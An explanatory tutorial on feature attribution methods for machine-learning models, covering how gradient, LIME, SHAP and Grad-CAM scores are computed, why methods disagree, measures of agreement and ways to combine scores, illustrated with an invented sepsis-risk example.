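# Combining and adapting feature attribution methods for domain experts

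## What feature attributions tell an expert, and what they leave unclear

A feature attribution method explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model. It takes the model and one input and returns a score for each feature of that input, such as a pixel, a word or a laboratory value. A positive score means the feature raised the prediction, a negative score means the feature lowered it, and a score further from zero means a larger contribution. In symbols, the model is a function $f$, the input is a list of $d$ numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, and the explanation is a list $\phi(x)$ of $d$ scores. The scores apply only to that prediction, so a feature that dominates one patient's result may hardly matter for the next patient.

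Domain experts, such as radiologists, intensive-care physicians, credit officers and judges, know the subject of a prediction but usually not how the model works. Some want to check a prediction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a doctor who sees that a model predicts flu, with sneezing and headache as evidence for it and the absence of fatigue as evidence against, and who weighs that list against medical knowledge. Others want to find a model's errors. The same paper describes a dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the outcome. An explanation that lists the ID number would expose this flaw, which would not show up in accuracy figures.

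Experts also use attributions to decide on an action or to justify one. A US lender that refuses a loan must send the applicant a notice with the "principal reasons". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a US bank's proposal to use attribution scores to pick those reasons.

Attributions describe the model, not the patient. In their survey of the mathematics, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out that most methods measure association relative to some reference, and that causal interpretations need assumptions that studies rarely state. For example, lactate rises in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen. A high score for lactate means that the model's output depended on the lactate value, not that lowering the lactate would lower the patient's risk.

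### How the main families compute their scores

The simplest family uses gradients. The gradient for a feature is a slope: how fast the output changes when that feature changes by a tiny amount and the others stay put. One backward pass through a neural network yields the slopes for all features, so gradients are cheap. But a slope covers only the immediate surroundings of the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-feature example in which the output climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so the gradient gives $x$ no credit, although $x$ alone lifted the output. Their own method, Integrated Gradients, adds up the slopes along the straight line from a reference input $x'$, the baseline, to the actual input:

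$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

With a baseline of 0, the slope in the example is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The integral is ½, and multiplying it by the factor of 2 in front gives $x$ a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the scores of Integrated Gradients add up to $f(x) - f(x')$.

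Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) also uses gradients, but it works on larger regions of an image. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a stack of coarse grids, each recording where in the image some visual pattern appears. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the class score with respect to each grid, averages it into one weight per grid, adds up the weighted grids and sets every negative value to zero. It then stretches the result, 14 by 14 cells in the networks used in the paper, over the image as a heat map. This map closely resembles the one made by covering parts of the image one at a time, but takes a small fraction of the computation. Because negative values are set to zero, the map shows only evidence for the class, so a radiologist cannot tell a region that counted against the diagnosis from one that played no role.

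Occlusion hides a patch of the input, runs the model again and records how far the score drops. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 methods work by removing features in this way and differ in three choices: how to remove a feature, which output to examine, and how to summarise the effects. A trained model usually cannot accept an input with missing features, so some methods put in a neutral value, some average over values from the data, and some train a separate model without the feature.

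LIME, developed by Ribeiro and colleagues, removes many features at once. It first divides the input into parts a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It then switches off random subsets of these parts, records the model's output for each altered copy, and fits a linear model with a limited number of non-zero coefficients, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The coefficients are the parts' scores. LIME needs many queries but no access to the inside of the model. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines the uncertainty that the sampling and fitting introduce. The choice of parts also limits what the scores can explain. For example, no single patch can account for a model labelling sepia-toned photographs as retro.

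Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. Here the players are the features, and $v(S)$ is the expected output of the model when only the features in the set $S$ are known. Imagine revealing the patient's values one at a time and noting how far each moves the prediction. When features interact, the order of revealing makes a difference, so the Shapley value averages over all orders:

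$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

$N$ is the set of all features, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$. Exact calculation is easy with five features, which have 32 subsets, but Sarpong and Commey consider it generally infeasible above about 20 features. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which defines $v$ as a conditional expectation and provides ways to approximate the resulting Shapley values. SHAP scores add up to the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction, called the base value. The paper also proves that LIME's linear fit returns Shapley values if it uses one particular weighting of the altered copies and no penalty on complexity.

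### The baseline

The baseline is the reference input against which a method measures a feature's contribution. Common choices are a black image, an average patient, a sample of training cases or a blurred copy of the input. The choice can change the scores a great deal. Lundberg and Lee show that, for a linear model with independent features, a feature's score is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. Suppose a patient has a lactate of 4 mmol/L. If the baseline is a general population with an average of 1.5, lactate's score is 2.5 times its coefficient. If the baseline is an intensive-care ward with an average of 3.5, the score for the same patient and model is 0.5 times the coefficient, a fifth as much.

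When features interact, changing the baseline can also change which of them gets the credit. Sarpong and Commey use the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each feature ½. With the baseline (1, 0), it gives the first feature 0 and the second 1, because only the second differs from the baseline. Both results are correct, but they explain the change in output from different baselines. An expert who does not know the baseline cannot tell which change the scores explain.

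Attributions are also ambiguous when features are correlated. To "remove" a patient's low blood pressure, a method can substitute a normal value and leave the rest of the record unchanged, which may produce a combination of values never seen in a real patient, or it can average over patients who resemble this one in the remaining features. The two procedures give the same result only when the features are independent, which medical measurements seldom are.

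Attribution scores can also differ in their units. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, distinguish scores that give the change in output per unit of a feature, such as a plain gradient, from scores that give the feature's total contribution, such as the gradient multiplied by the input. They advise comparing scores only with others of the same kind. A clinician who reads a per-unit score as a total will misjudge any feature whose value is far from the baseline.

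### Four qualities of an explanation

Faithfulness is how well the attribution scores match what the model does when features change or disappear. Robustness is how little the scores change when the input changes slightly. Plausibility is how well the scores match what an expert expects to matter, regardless of what the model used. Intelligibility is how well a person can understand the explanation and use it for a stated task. Terms vary between papers, with "fidelity" often used for faithfulness and "sensitivity" for a lack of robustness, and authors sometimes treat two of these qualities as one.

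An explanation can be faithful and intelligible without being plausible. A text classifier from Ribeiro and colleagues sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism and got 94% of unseen posts right. For one post, LIME put weight on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". This explanation was implausible, since nobody who knows the subject would expect these words to matter. But it was very likely faithful, because "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. It was also intelligible, since a reader could tell from a short list of words that the classifier would fail on posts from anywhere else.

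For the same classifier, an explanation that listed "God" and "church" at the top would look more plausible but would be wrong. Giving the same list for every post would be perfectly robust, because a constant explanation always achieves the best possible sensitivity, as Yeh and colleagues note, but it would be worthless. A score for each word in the vocabulary might be faithful, but Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020) warn in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* that an explanation that uses every feature may be too hard for its user to understand.

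Of these failures, a plausible but unfaithful explanation is the hardest for an expert to notice. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model arrived at it. They call this possibly the worst case. Sarpong and Commey review experiments in which guided backpropagation, a gradient method that produces crisp outlines of objects, yielded visually similar maps after the network's weights were replaced with random numbers. Such a map can look right to a radiologist even though it carries almost no information about the model.

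Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. Better performance by the user doesn't prove faithfulness either. They construct a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to rely on the better-looking explanations and would make better decisions, even though every highlight was arbitrary.

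### Measuring robustness and faithfulness

Robustness and faithfulness have numerical measures that need no human judge. Average sensitivity, in the compact notation of Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, is

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\mathrm{AVG}}(\phi, x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[\,\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x + \varepsilon) \rVert\,\big]$$

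To compute this measure, one adds a small random disturbance $\varepsilon$ to the input, recomputes the explanation, measures the distance between the old and new scores, and averages over many disturbances. Lower values are better. The original definition by Bhatt and colleagues counts only neighbouring inputs with the same model output, which is sensible because an explanation should change when the prediction does. Halving all the scores also halves the measure, so methods should be compared only when their scores are on a common scale.

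For faithfulness, Yeh and colleagues proposed infidelity:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi, f, x) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I^{\top}\phi(x) - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

$I$ is a deliberate, sizeable change to the input, such as setting some features to their baseline values, and $f(x) - f(x - I)$ is the resulting change in the model's output. The sum of each feature's change times its score, $I^{\top}\phi(x)$, is the output change that the explanation implies. Infidelity is the average squared difference between these two output changes, and again lower is better.

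Changing the choice of $I$ can reverse which of two explanations has the lower infidelity. Take $f = x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1) again and compare the scores (½, ½) with the plain gradient, (1, 1). If $I$ sets one feature at a time to zero, the output falls by 1. The scores (½, ½) imply a fall of ½ and have an infidelity of ¼, while the gradient implies a fall of 1 and has an infidelity of 0. If $I$ sets both features to zero together, the output still falls by 1, but the scores (½, ½) now imply a fall of 1 and have an infidelity of 0, while the gradient implies a fall of 2 and has an infidelity of 1.

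Changing the measure can have the same effect. Two common alternatives to infidelity are sufficiency, which checks whether the prediction holds when only the top-scoring features are kept, and comprehensiveness, which checks whether it drops sharply when those features are deleted. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of these three measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. A claim that one explanation is more faithful than another therefore needs to specify the measure and the kind of input change used.

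Robustness and faithfulness need not conflict. Yeh and colleagues found that averaging an explanation over a small neighbourhood of the input improves both in most cases, as long as the averaging is moderate.

### Two remedies, and an example

Different attribution methods often give an expert different scores for the same prediction. The scores also often come in a form that does not fit the expert's question.

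To address disagreement between methods, researchers have proposed merging the scores that several methods give for the same prediction of the same model into a single set, called a combined explanation or ensemble. Decker and colleagues argue that each method derives importance differently and has its own strengths and shortcomings, so a suitable mixture may do better than its parts. The ensemble has to outperform the best single method, meaning the member that scores best on the chosen measure when used alone. In an early example, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map, pixel by pixel, to get a picture that was both specific to the class and detailed. Guided backpropagation depends little on the network's weights, so some of that detail may reflect the image more than the model.

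The other remedy is task adjustment, which means changing the features, baseline, level of detail or weights of an attribution to suit the question the expert has to answer. LIME already does this in a simple way, since it reports words even where the model computes with numerical codes that no reader could interpret. A team can apply both remedies to the same model. Merging alone does not make scores readable, and an expert who can read one method's scores still does not know whether another method would have given different ones.

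An invented case illustrates both. A hospital model uses five features to predict a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction of the body to infection. For one patient, three attribution methods give the scores below. Positive scores raise the predicted risk and negative scores lower it, and the absolute values in each column add up to 1.

| Feature | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
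| Lactate | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Respiratory rate | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Blood pressure | 0.15 | 0.30 | -0.20 |
| Age | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| White-cell count | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

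## Measuring how far the methods agree

In the sepsis example, methods A and B rank lactate first and the white-cell count last, while method C gives the white-cell count more than half of its total score. How well the three methods agree depends on whether one compares the features they select, the order of those features, or the signs of their scores.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists about which of these differences mattered to them. All worked at US technology and finance companies and regularly used LIME, SHAP or gradient methods. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Of the 25, 21 counted different top features as disagreement, usually among the first five to ten, 19 counted opposite signs, and 18 counted a different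 order among the top features. Sixteen also checked the relative order of particular features, such as salary and credit score in a loan decision. All but one thought raw scores from different methods were not comparable, because LIME returns the coefficients of a linear fit and SHAP returns Shapley values.

Krishna and colleagues therefore built their measures from sets, ranks and signs rather than raw scores. The measures reflect how data scientists read attributions, because those were the people they asked, and a physician might care about other differences.

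### Six measures of agreement

Four of the measures compare the top $k$ features of two explanations, meaning those with the largest attributions in absolute value. $T_a$ and $T_b$ are the two sets of top features.

- Feature agreement is the share of top features that the explanations have in common, $|T_a \cap T_b| / k$.
- Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists, and again divides by $k$.
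- Sign agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same sign in both explanations.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign.

The other two measures cover any set of $n$ features that the user selects, including all of them.

- Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient. If no two features tie, it equals $1 - 6\sum_i d_i^2 / \big(n(n^2-1)\big)$, where $d_i$ is the difference between feature $i$'s two ranks. Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give −1.
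- Pairwise rank agreement is the share of all feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

With $k = 3$, the top features are lactate, respiratory rate and blood pressure for method A, and white-cell count, blood pressure and lactate for method C. The lists share lactate and blood pressure, so feature agreement is 2/3. Lactate is first in A and third in C, and blood pressure is third in A and second in C, so rank agreement is 0. Blood pressure raises the risk in A and lowers it in C, so only lactate has the same sign in both, and sign agreement is 1/3. Over all five features, the squared rank differences add up to 26, so the rank correlation is $1 - 156/120 = -0.3$.

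| Measure | A and B | A and C | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement, top 3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement, top 3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement, top 3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Signed rank agreement, top 3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Rank correlation, all 5 | 0.7 | -0.3 | -0.2 |
| Pairwise rank agreement, all 5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Feature agreement is 2/3 for every pair, even though C's top feature is missing from the other two lists. That is only slightly above the 0.6 that two methods would average if each picked three of the five features at random. The scores also depend on $k$. At $k = 1$, A and B agree completely and C agrees with neither, while at $k = 5$ every pair scores 1.

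Rank agreement gives B and C a score of 1/3 because blood pressure is second in both lists. But blood pressure raises the risk in B and lowers it in C, which a clinician would probably consider the most serious conflict in the table. Signed rank agreement doesn't count this as a match. Both measures count a feature only if it has the same position in both lists, so two lists with the same three features in rotated order would score 0.

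Rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement use the whole ranking but ignore signs. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) show a pair of explanations with a Spearman correlation of 1.00 but a Pearson correlation of −0.83 between the raw scores. Rank correlation also gives a swap between the last two features the same weight as a swap between the first two. None of the six measures reflects how large the scores are. If C had given the white-cell count 0.21 instead of 0.60, nothing in the table would change. A single agreement figure is therefore hard to interpret, and anyone who reports one should at least state $k$ and add a measure that takes signs into account.

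### How much methods disagree in practice

Krishna and colleagues applied six attribution methods to models trained on four datasets. The methods were LIME, KernelSHAP (which approximates SHAP by sampling), the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, Integrated Gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. The two tabular datasets were COMPAS, which has seven features for 4,937 criminal defendants, and German Credit, which has twenty features for 1,000 loan applicants. On each, the team trained a logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and gradient-boosted trees. They also explained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, and a recurrent network that sorts news sentences by topic.

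For the neural network on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. Feature agreement looked somewhat better, but the team compared the top five of only seven features, so any two lists share at least three, and random lists would score 0.71 on average. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit than on COMPAS, and the neural network showed similar or stronger disagreement compared with logistic regression.

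The gradient methods formed two groups. The plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but agreement between the groups was consistently poor. This grouping matches the distinction Yeh and colleagues drew between scores per unit of a feature and scores for its total contribution.

On the news sentences, the team compared the top 11 words, a quarter of an average sentence. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Krishna and colleagues describe this as disagreement on over 90% of the top features. That overstates the disagreement, because a word that both methods select but rank one position apart also counts as a mismatch. Feature agreement between the gradient and gradient times input was 0.61.

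The image results varied most. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which score patches of the image, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the level of detail explains the gap. It may, but their comparison changed the methods as well as the level of detail. LIME and KernelSHAP both fit a linear model to copies of the image with patches switched off, so one would expect them to agree anyway.

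In a separate study, the team showed 25 people (24 according to the paper's introduction) pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. About half were academics, and the rest worked in industry. A third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's general reputation, such as its theory or how recent it was, and another 32% were that one explanation better matched the participant's intuition. Of the 14 participants who had encountered disagreement in their own work, seven used a personal rule of thumb, five had no way to resolve it and two suggested measuring fidelity. People who choose the explanation that matches their intuition are selecting for plausibility, so they will tend to reject explanations that reveal an unexpected flaw in the model.

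Attribution methods also disagree on medical images. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025), in *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection*, trained an image network on chest X-rays from the public MIMIC-CXR collection to tell healthy lungs from five conditions, including lung cancer. They compared the top $n$% of pixels from LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM and found consistently low overlap, a measure that amounts to feature agreement with pixels as features. The three methods also often missed the regions that radiologists had marked in 921 X-rays from another collection. One radiologist then rated explanations for 60 X-rays from 0 (clinically irrelevant) to 3 (fully relevant) and mostly gave zeros, noting highlights in clear areas of lung or outside the lungs.

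These findings are a serious warning about showing such maps to radiologists, but they don't establish the cause. Grad-CAM draws smooth blobs from a coarse grid and LIME colours whole patches, so some pixels will differ even when the methods point to the same part of the lung. The low ratings show that the maps were implausible, but the network may have relied on areas outside the lungs, in which case an implausible map would be faithful. Rafferty and colleagues also used this comparison to support their own explanation method, and only one radiologist rated the maps.

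The level of agreement between attribution methods on one model may not hold for another, even if the two models perform equally well. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, trained 100 networks on each of three tabular datasets and 20 on news sentences. The networks for a given dataset differed only in their random starting weights, and the team kept those within five percentage points of the best accuracy. For each network, they ranked ten pairs of attribution methods from most to least agreeing. Under the feature disagreement measure, the correlation between two networks' rankings averaged about 0.65 but varied widely. No pair of methods disagreed strongly on every dataset and measure. A hospital that retrains its model should therefore measure agreement again.

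### Why methods disagree

Some methods disagree because they compute different quantities. In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) sort methods into four groups. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad measure how sensitive the output is to a feature. Gradient times input and related methods estimate a feature's contribution relative to a fixed reference, usually zero. Integrated Gradients and similar methods let the user choose the reference. Methods based on Shapley values compare the prediction with the average prediction.

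Koenen and Wright illustrate the groups with simulated data in which the outcome is $X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4$ plus noise. $X_1$ has a mean of 0 and $X_2$ a mean of 2. If a model has learned the formula, then for a case with $X_1 = 1$ and $X_2 = 2.5$, the gradient is 1 for both features. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives them 1 and 2.5, which ranks $X_2$ first. With the mean as the baseline, it gives 1 and 0.5, which ranks $X_1$ first. All three sets of scores are correct, but the first measures sensitivity, the second measures contribution relative to zero, and the third measures departure from the average.

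The same example explains why two ways of checking agreement can lead to opposite conclusions. Changing the baseline shifts every score for $X_2$ by 2. Across many cases, the two sets of scores for $X_2$ therefore have a correlation of 1, even though the order of $X_1$ and $X_2$ within a case can reverse. On COMPAS, Koenen and Wright reproduced the poor rank agreement that Krishna and colleagues had found, but when they compared scores one feature at a time, they also found high correlations between the methods that do not use plain gradients. In their simulations, most methods other than plain gradients largely agreed after standard scaling, which centres the data on zero. They conclude that different baselines are the main cause of disagreement. However, their simulated data had no correlated features or interactions, so the simulations could not show whether these also cause disagreement.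 High correlations for each feature are also of limited use to a clinician looking at one patient, who reads the order of features within that case, which a change of baseline can reverse.

Methods can also disagree when features depend on each other. Suppose a patient's record lists the same lactate result in two columns and the model uses only the first. A Shapley method that replaces missing values without regard to the other columns gives the first column all the credit. A Shapley method that averages over patients with similar known values gives each column half, because knowing either one is enough to predict the output. Both versions are called SHAP, but Sarpong and Commey cite a theorem that their results can differ by an arbitrary factor when features are perfectly correlated.

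Methods also disagree when the model's response is curved. Once the output has levelled off, as in the example from Sundararajan and colleagues, the gradient is at or near zero, but Integrated Gradients still attributes the whole rise in output to the feature.

Interactions have a similar effect, and here the differences follow a simple rule. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, split a model's output into parts:

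$$f(x) = f_\varnothing + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j) + \dots$$

The term $f_\varnothing$ is the average prediction for a set of reference cases, $f_i$ is the change when feature $i$ alone takes the patient's value, and $f_{ij}$ is the extra change when features $i$ and $j$ both take the patient's values. A partial dependence plot, which shows the average prediction as one feature varies, contains only $f_i$. SHAP adds half of $f_{ij}$ to each feature's score. Permutation importance, which replaces a feature with values from other cases and records the effect, adds all of $f_{ij}$ to each. In the earlier example, $f = x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), the whole output comes from the interaction, so each feature scores 0 under partial dependence, ½ under SHAP and 1 under permutation importance.

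If the model has no interactions, all three methods give the same scores, apart from a constant in the partial dependence plot. If they disagree on the same reference cases, the expert can therefore learn something useful from the disagreement, which is that the effect of one feature in the model depends on another.

Finally, some disagreement is sampling noise. Müller and colleagues ran KernelSHAP repeatedly on the same predictions for a breast cancer dataset with 30 features. With 25 samples, the default in a widely used software library, the scores from different runs were tens of thousands apart on average, probably because 25 samples cannot determine 30 scores. The average distance fell to 0.45 with 50 samples and 0.21 with 125. Some models needed many more samples than others for stable explanations, so a sample size that works for one model may be too small for another.

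### Investigating a disagreement

Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share the same settings, including the baseline and the treatment of missing features. They propose a protocol with four steps:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output of the model and use the same features at the same level of detail.
2. Compare how the methods treat missing features and which baselines they use.
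3. Estimate each method's approximation error by comparing it with a run that has a larger computing budget.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the first three steps reveal no difference that could explain it.

Suppose the hospital applies the protocol to methods A and C. If A explains the predicted probability of sepsis and C explains the log-odds, the team should recompute one of them. The team should then compare the baselines. If low blood pressure raises the predicted risk and the patient's systolic pressure is 100, blood pressure gets a positive score against a baseline of healthy adults averaging 120, but a negative score against a baseline of intensive-care patients averaging 90. The conflict over the sign would then disappear once the clinicians decided which comparison they wanted. If C is a sampling method, the team should also rerun it with many more samples to see whether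 the white-cell count keeps its score of 0.60.

Most published comparisons would not reach the last step. Rafferty and colleagues' comparison of patches with a coarse grid would stop at the first step, and a comparison of plain gradients with KernelSHAP would stop at the second, because the two methods compute different quantities by definition. For such pairs, the protocol shows why the scores differ, but the team still has to decide which quantity the expert needs. Sarpong and Commey cite an impossibility theorem that no attribution method can have every desirable property, so better settings cannot remove every conflict either.

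### Reducing disagreement by splitting the input space

When feature interactions cause the disagreement, Laberge and colleagues suggest dividing the cases into regions where the model has fewer interactions. In their simplest example, the model returns $x_0$ if $x_1 \geq 0$ and $x_2$ otherwise. Over the whole dataset, partial dependence, SHAP and permutation importance disagree strongly about the importance of $x_1$, which only determines which of the other two features the model returns. After a split at $x_1 = 0.02$, the model is practically linear on either side, and the methods agree closely.

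To find such splits automatically, Laberge and colleagues measure how much of the model its single-feature parts fail to capture:

$$L(B) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim B}\Big[\Big(f(x) - f_\varnothing - \sum_i f_i(x_i)\Big)^2\Big]$$

$B$ is the set of reference cases. If the model has no interactions, $L$ is zero. The procedure tries many features and thresholds, chooses the split that gives the lowest total $L$ across the two resulting groups, and repeats this within each group. This produces a decision tree whose leaves are the regions. The methods then explain each prediction using only the reference cases from its region. Laberge and colleagues report that this can increase agreement for random forests and gradient-boosted trees on six real datasets.

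A split changes what the scores mean. If the tree for the sepsis model separated patients over 65 from younger ones, an older patient's scores would describe how that patient differs from other older patients. Age might then receive a score near zero even though the model treats the two groups quite differently. Laberge and colleagues recommend showing the tree together with the regional scores, because an expert who saw only the scores would miss the effect of the feature that defined the region.

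Two more recent papers extend the idea. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) identifies interactions and dependence between features as the two main sources of disagreement and chooses regions that reduce both. *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping* (Laberge and Ahmad) keeps the dataset whole and groups interacting features, giving each group a single score. It proves that if no interactions remain between the groups, one explanation is the best on all faithfulness measures. In the example $f = x_1 x_2$, grouping the two features gives the group a score of 1 under all three methods. However, a group's score doesn't show what each feature contributed.

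### Agreement does not guarantee correctness

Agreement between two methods does not confirm that either is right, because methods that work in similar ways can make the same mistake. For example, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad agreed consistently in Krishna and colleagues' experiments, yet where the model's output has levelled off, both give a score near zero to a feature that produced almost all of that output.

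An attacker can make LIME and KernelSHAP fail together. Both query the model with artificial inputs that often don't resemble real data. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack in which someone trains a model to discriminate on real cases but not on these artificial ones. Both methods then produce harmless-looking explanations, so an auditor who used one to check the other could find that they agree and see no sign of discrimination.

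Schwarzschild and colleagues showed that one can also train a model so that its explanations agree. They added an agreement term to the training loss, the quantity that a network minimises as it learns:

$$L = (1 - \lambda)\,\ell_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,\big[\mu\, s(E_1, E_2) + (1 - \mu)\, p(E_1, E_2)\big]$$

Here $\ell_{\text{task}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong predictions, $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the scores from two attribution methods, $s$ is their Spearman correlation and $p$ their Pearson correlation. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much agreement counts relative to accuracy, and $\mu$ sets the balance between the two correlations. The paper prints a plus sign before $\lambda$, but training minimises the loss, so the correlations must enter with a minus sign to reward agreement. The two methods were the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. Ranks change in jumps, which gradient-based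 training cannot handle, so the team used a smooth approximation of the ranks.

They tested this on small neural networks for three tabular datasets. With $\lambda = 0.5$, pairwise rank agreement between the gradient and Integrated Gradients on a housing dataset rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not used in training, rose from 56% to 79%. On a dataset of electricity prices, the networks lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. All the networks remained more accurate than a linear model, which is an important comparison because a linear model would be easier to explain.

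Schwarzschild and colleagues checked whether the methods might now be agreeing on worthless scores. They added random features with no predictive value and counted how often at least one appeared among the top five. For LIME on the electricity data, this share fell slightly, from 11.8% to 9.1%. Random scores would have produced a share of over 98%, so the explanations carried some information. But the test only covers features that no sensible model would use, so it cannot show whether the methods divide the credit correctly among the features that matter.

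The extra agreement came from a change in the model, since the attribution methods stayed the same. Part of the effect arose because the trained networks were closer to linear, and methods give more similar results when a model is simple. But near-linearity was not enough by itself, since agreement hardly improved when the team made networks similarly close to linear through weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights.

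It may be reasonable for a team that can retrain its model to accept slightly lower accuracy in return for explanations that depend less on the choice of method. Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that it is unknown whether people make better judgements with such a model. The explanations also apply only to the retrained model, so they cannot settle a disagreement about the original one. An auditor should ask whether agreement was part of the training objective before accepting high agreement as evidence of sound explanations, because a developer can raise agreement without measuring faithfulness.

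## Combining methods by averaging or voting

If attribution methods still disagree after a team has matched their settings, the team can combine their results into one explanation. The simplest ways are to average the scores or to treat each method's ranking as a vote. Much of the result depends on decisions the team makes beforehand. It has to make sure that all methods explain the same output, map their scores to the same features, decide how to handle negative scores, and put all the scores on one scale.

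### Output, features and signs

Matching the output and the features is also the first step of Sarpong and Commey's protocol for investigating a disagreement. If a model distinguishes several diseases, for example, the methods must all explain the score for the same disease.

If the methods score features at different levels of detail, converting to the coarser level is usually safer, for example by adding up pixel scores within each patch. Stretching a coarse Grad-CAM grid over single pixels creates detail that the method never computed. For text, *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages the scores of tokens, which are words or parts of words, to get sentence scores. Averaging and adding can rank sentences differently. A sentence of ten tokens scoring 0.02 each has a higher sum than a sentence of two tokens scoring 0.05 each (0.20 versus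 0.10), but a lower average (0.02 versus 0.05). SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores add up to a change in the output, and only a sum preserves this property.

The ranking also depends on how the team handles the signs of the scores. In the sepsis example, blood pressure scored 0.15, 0.30 and −0.20. If the team keeps the signs, the average is 0.083 and blood pressure comes last. If it uses absolute values, the average is 0.217 and blood pressure comes third. If it sets negative scores to zero, as Grad-CAM does, the average is 0.15 and blood pressure comes fourth. Absolute values suit a clinician who asks which measurements mattered at all, but they cannot show whether a measurement raised or lowered the risk.

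*When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) points out that signed scores can also cancel out, so a feature's mean score may be zero even when every method gives it a non-zero score. It proposes an ensemble that ranks features by the absolute size of their scores and adds a penalty when the methods disagree about the sign.

### Normalisation

Attribution methods produce numbers of very different sizes, so without normalisation the method with the largest numbers would dominate the average. Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, scale each heat map so that its pixel scores add up to one. Hryniewska-Guzik, Sawicki and Biecek (2024), in *NormEnsembleXAI*, compare three other options, each of which uses statistics from all of a method's scores across all cases:

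- Standardisation subtracts the method's mean score and divides by its standard deviation.
- Robust standardisation subtracts the median and divides by the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the scores.
- Second-moment scaling divides by the standard deviation without subtracting anything.

The table shows the sepsis patient's scores after applying each of these options and then averaging across the three methods. For simplicity, each method's statistics come from this one patient's five scores.

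| Feature | Absolute values add up to 1 | Second-moment scaling | Standardisation | Robust standardisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 0.28 | 2.17 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Respiratory rate | 0.15 | 1.14 | -0.11 | 0.08 |
| Blood pressure | 0.08 | 1.01 | -0.24 | -1.28 |
| Age | 0.11 | 0.89 | -0.36 | -0.19 |
| White-cell count | 0.23 | 1.04 | -0.21 | 2.58 |

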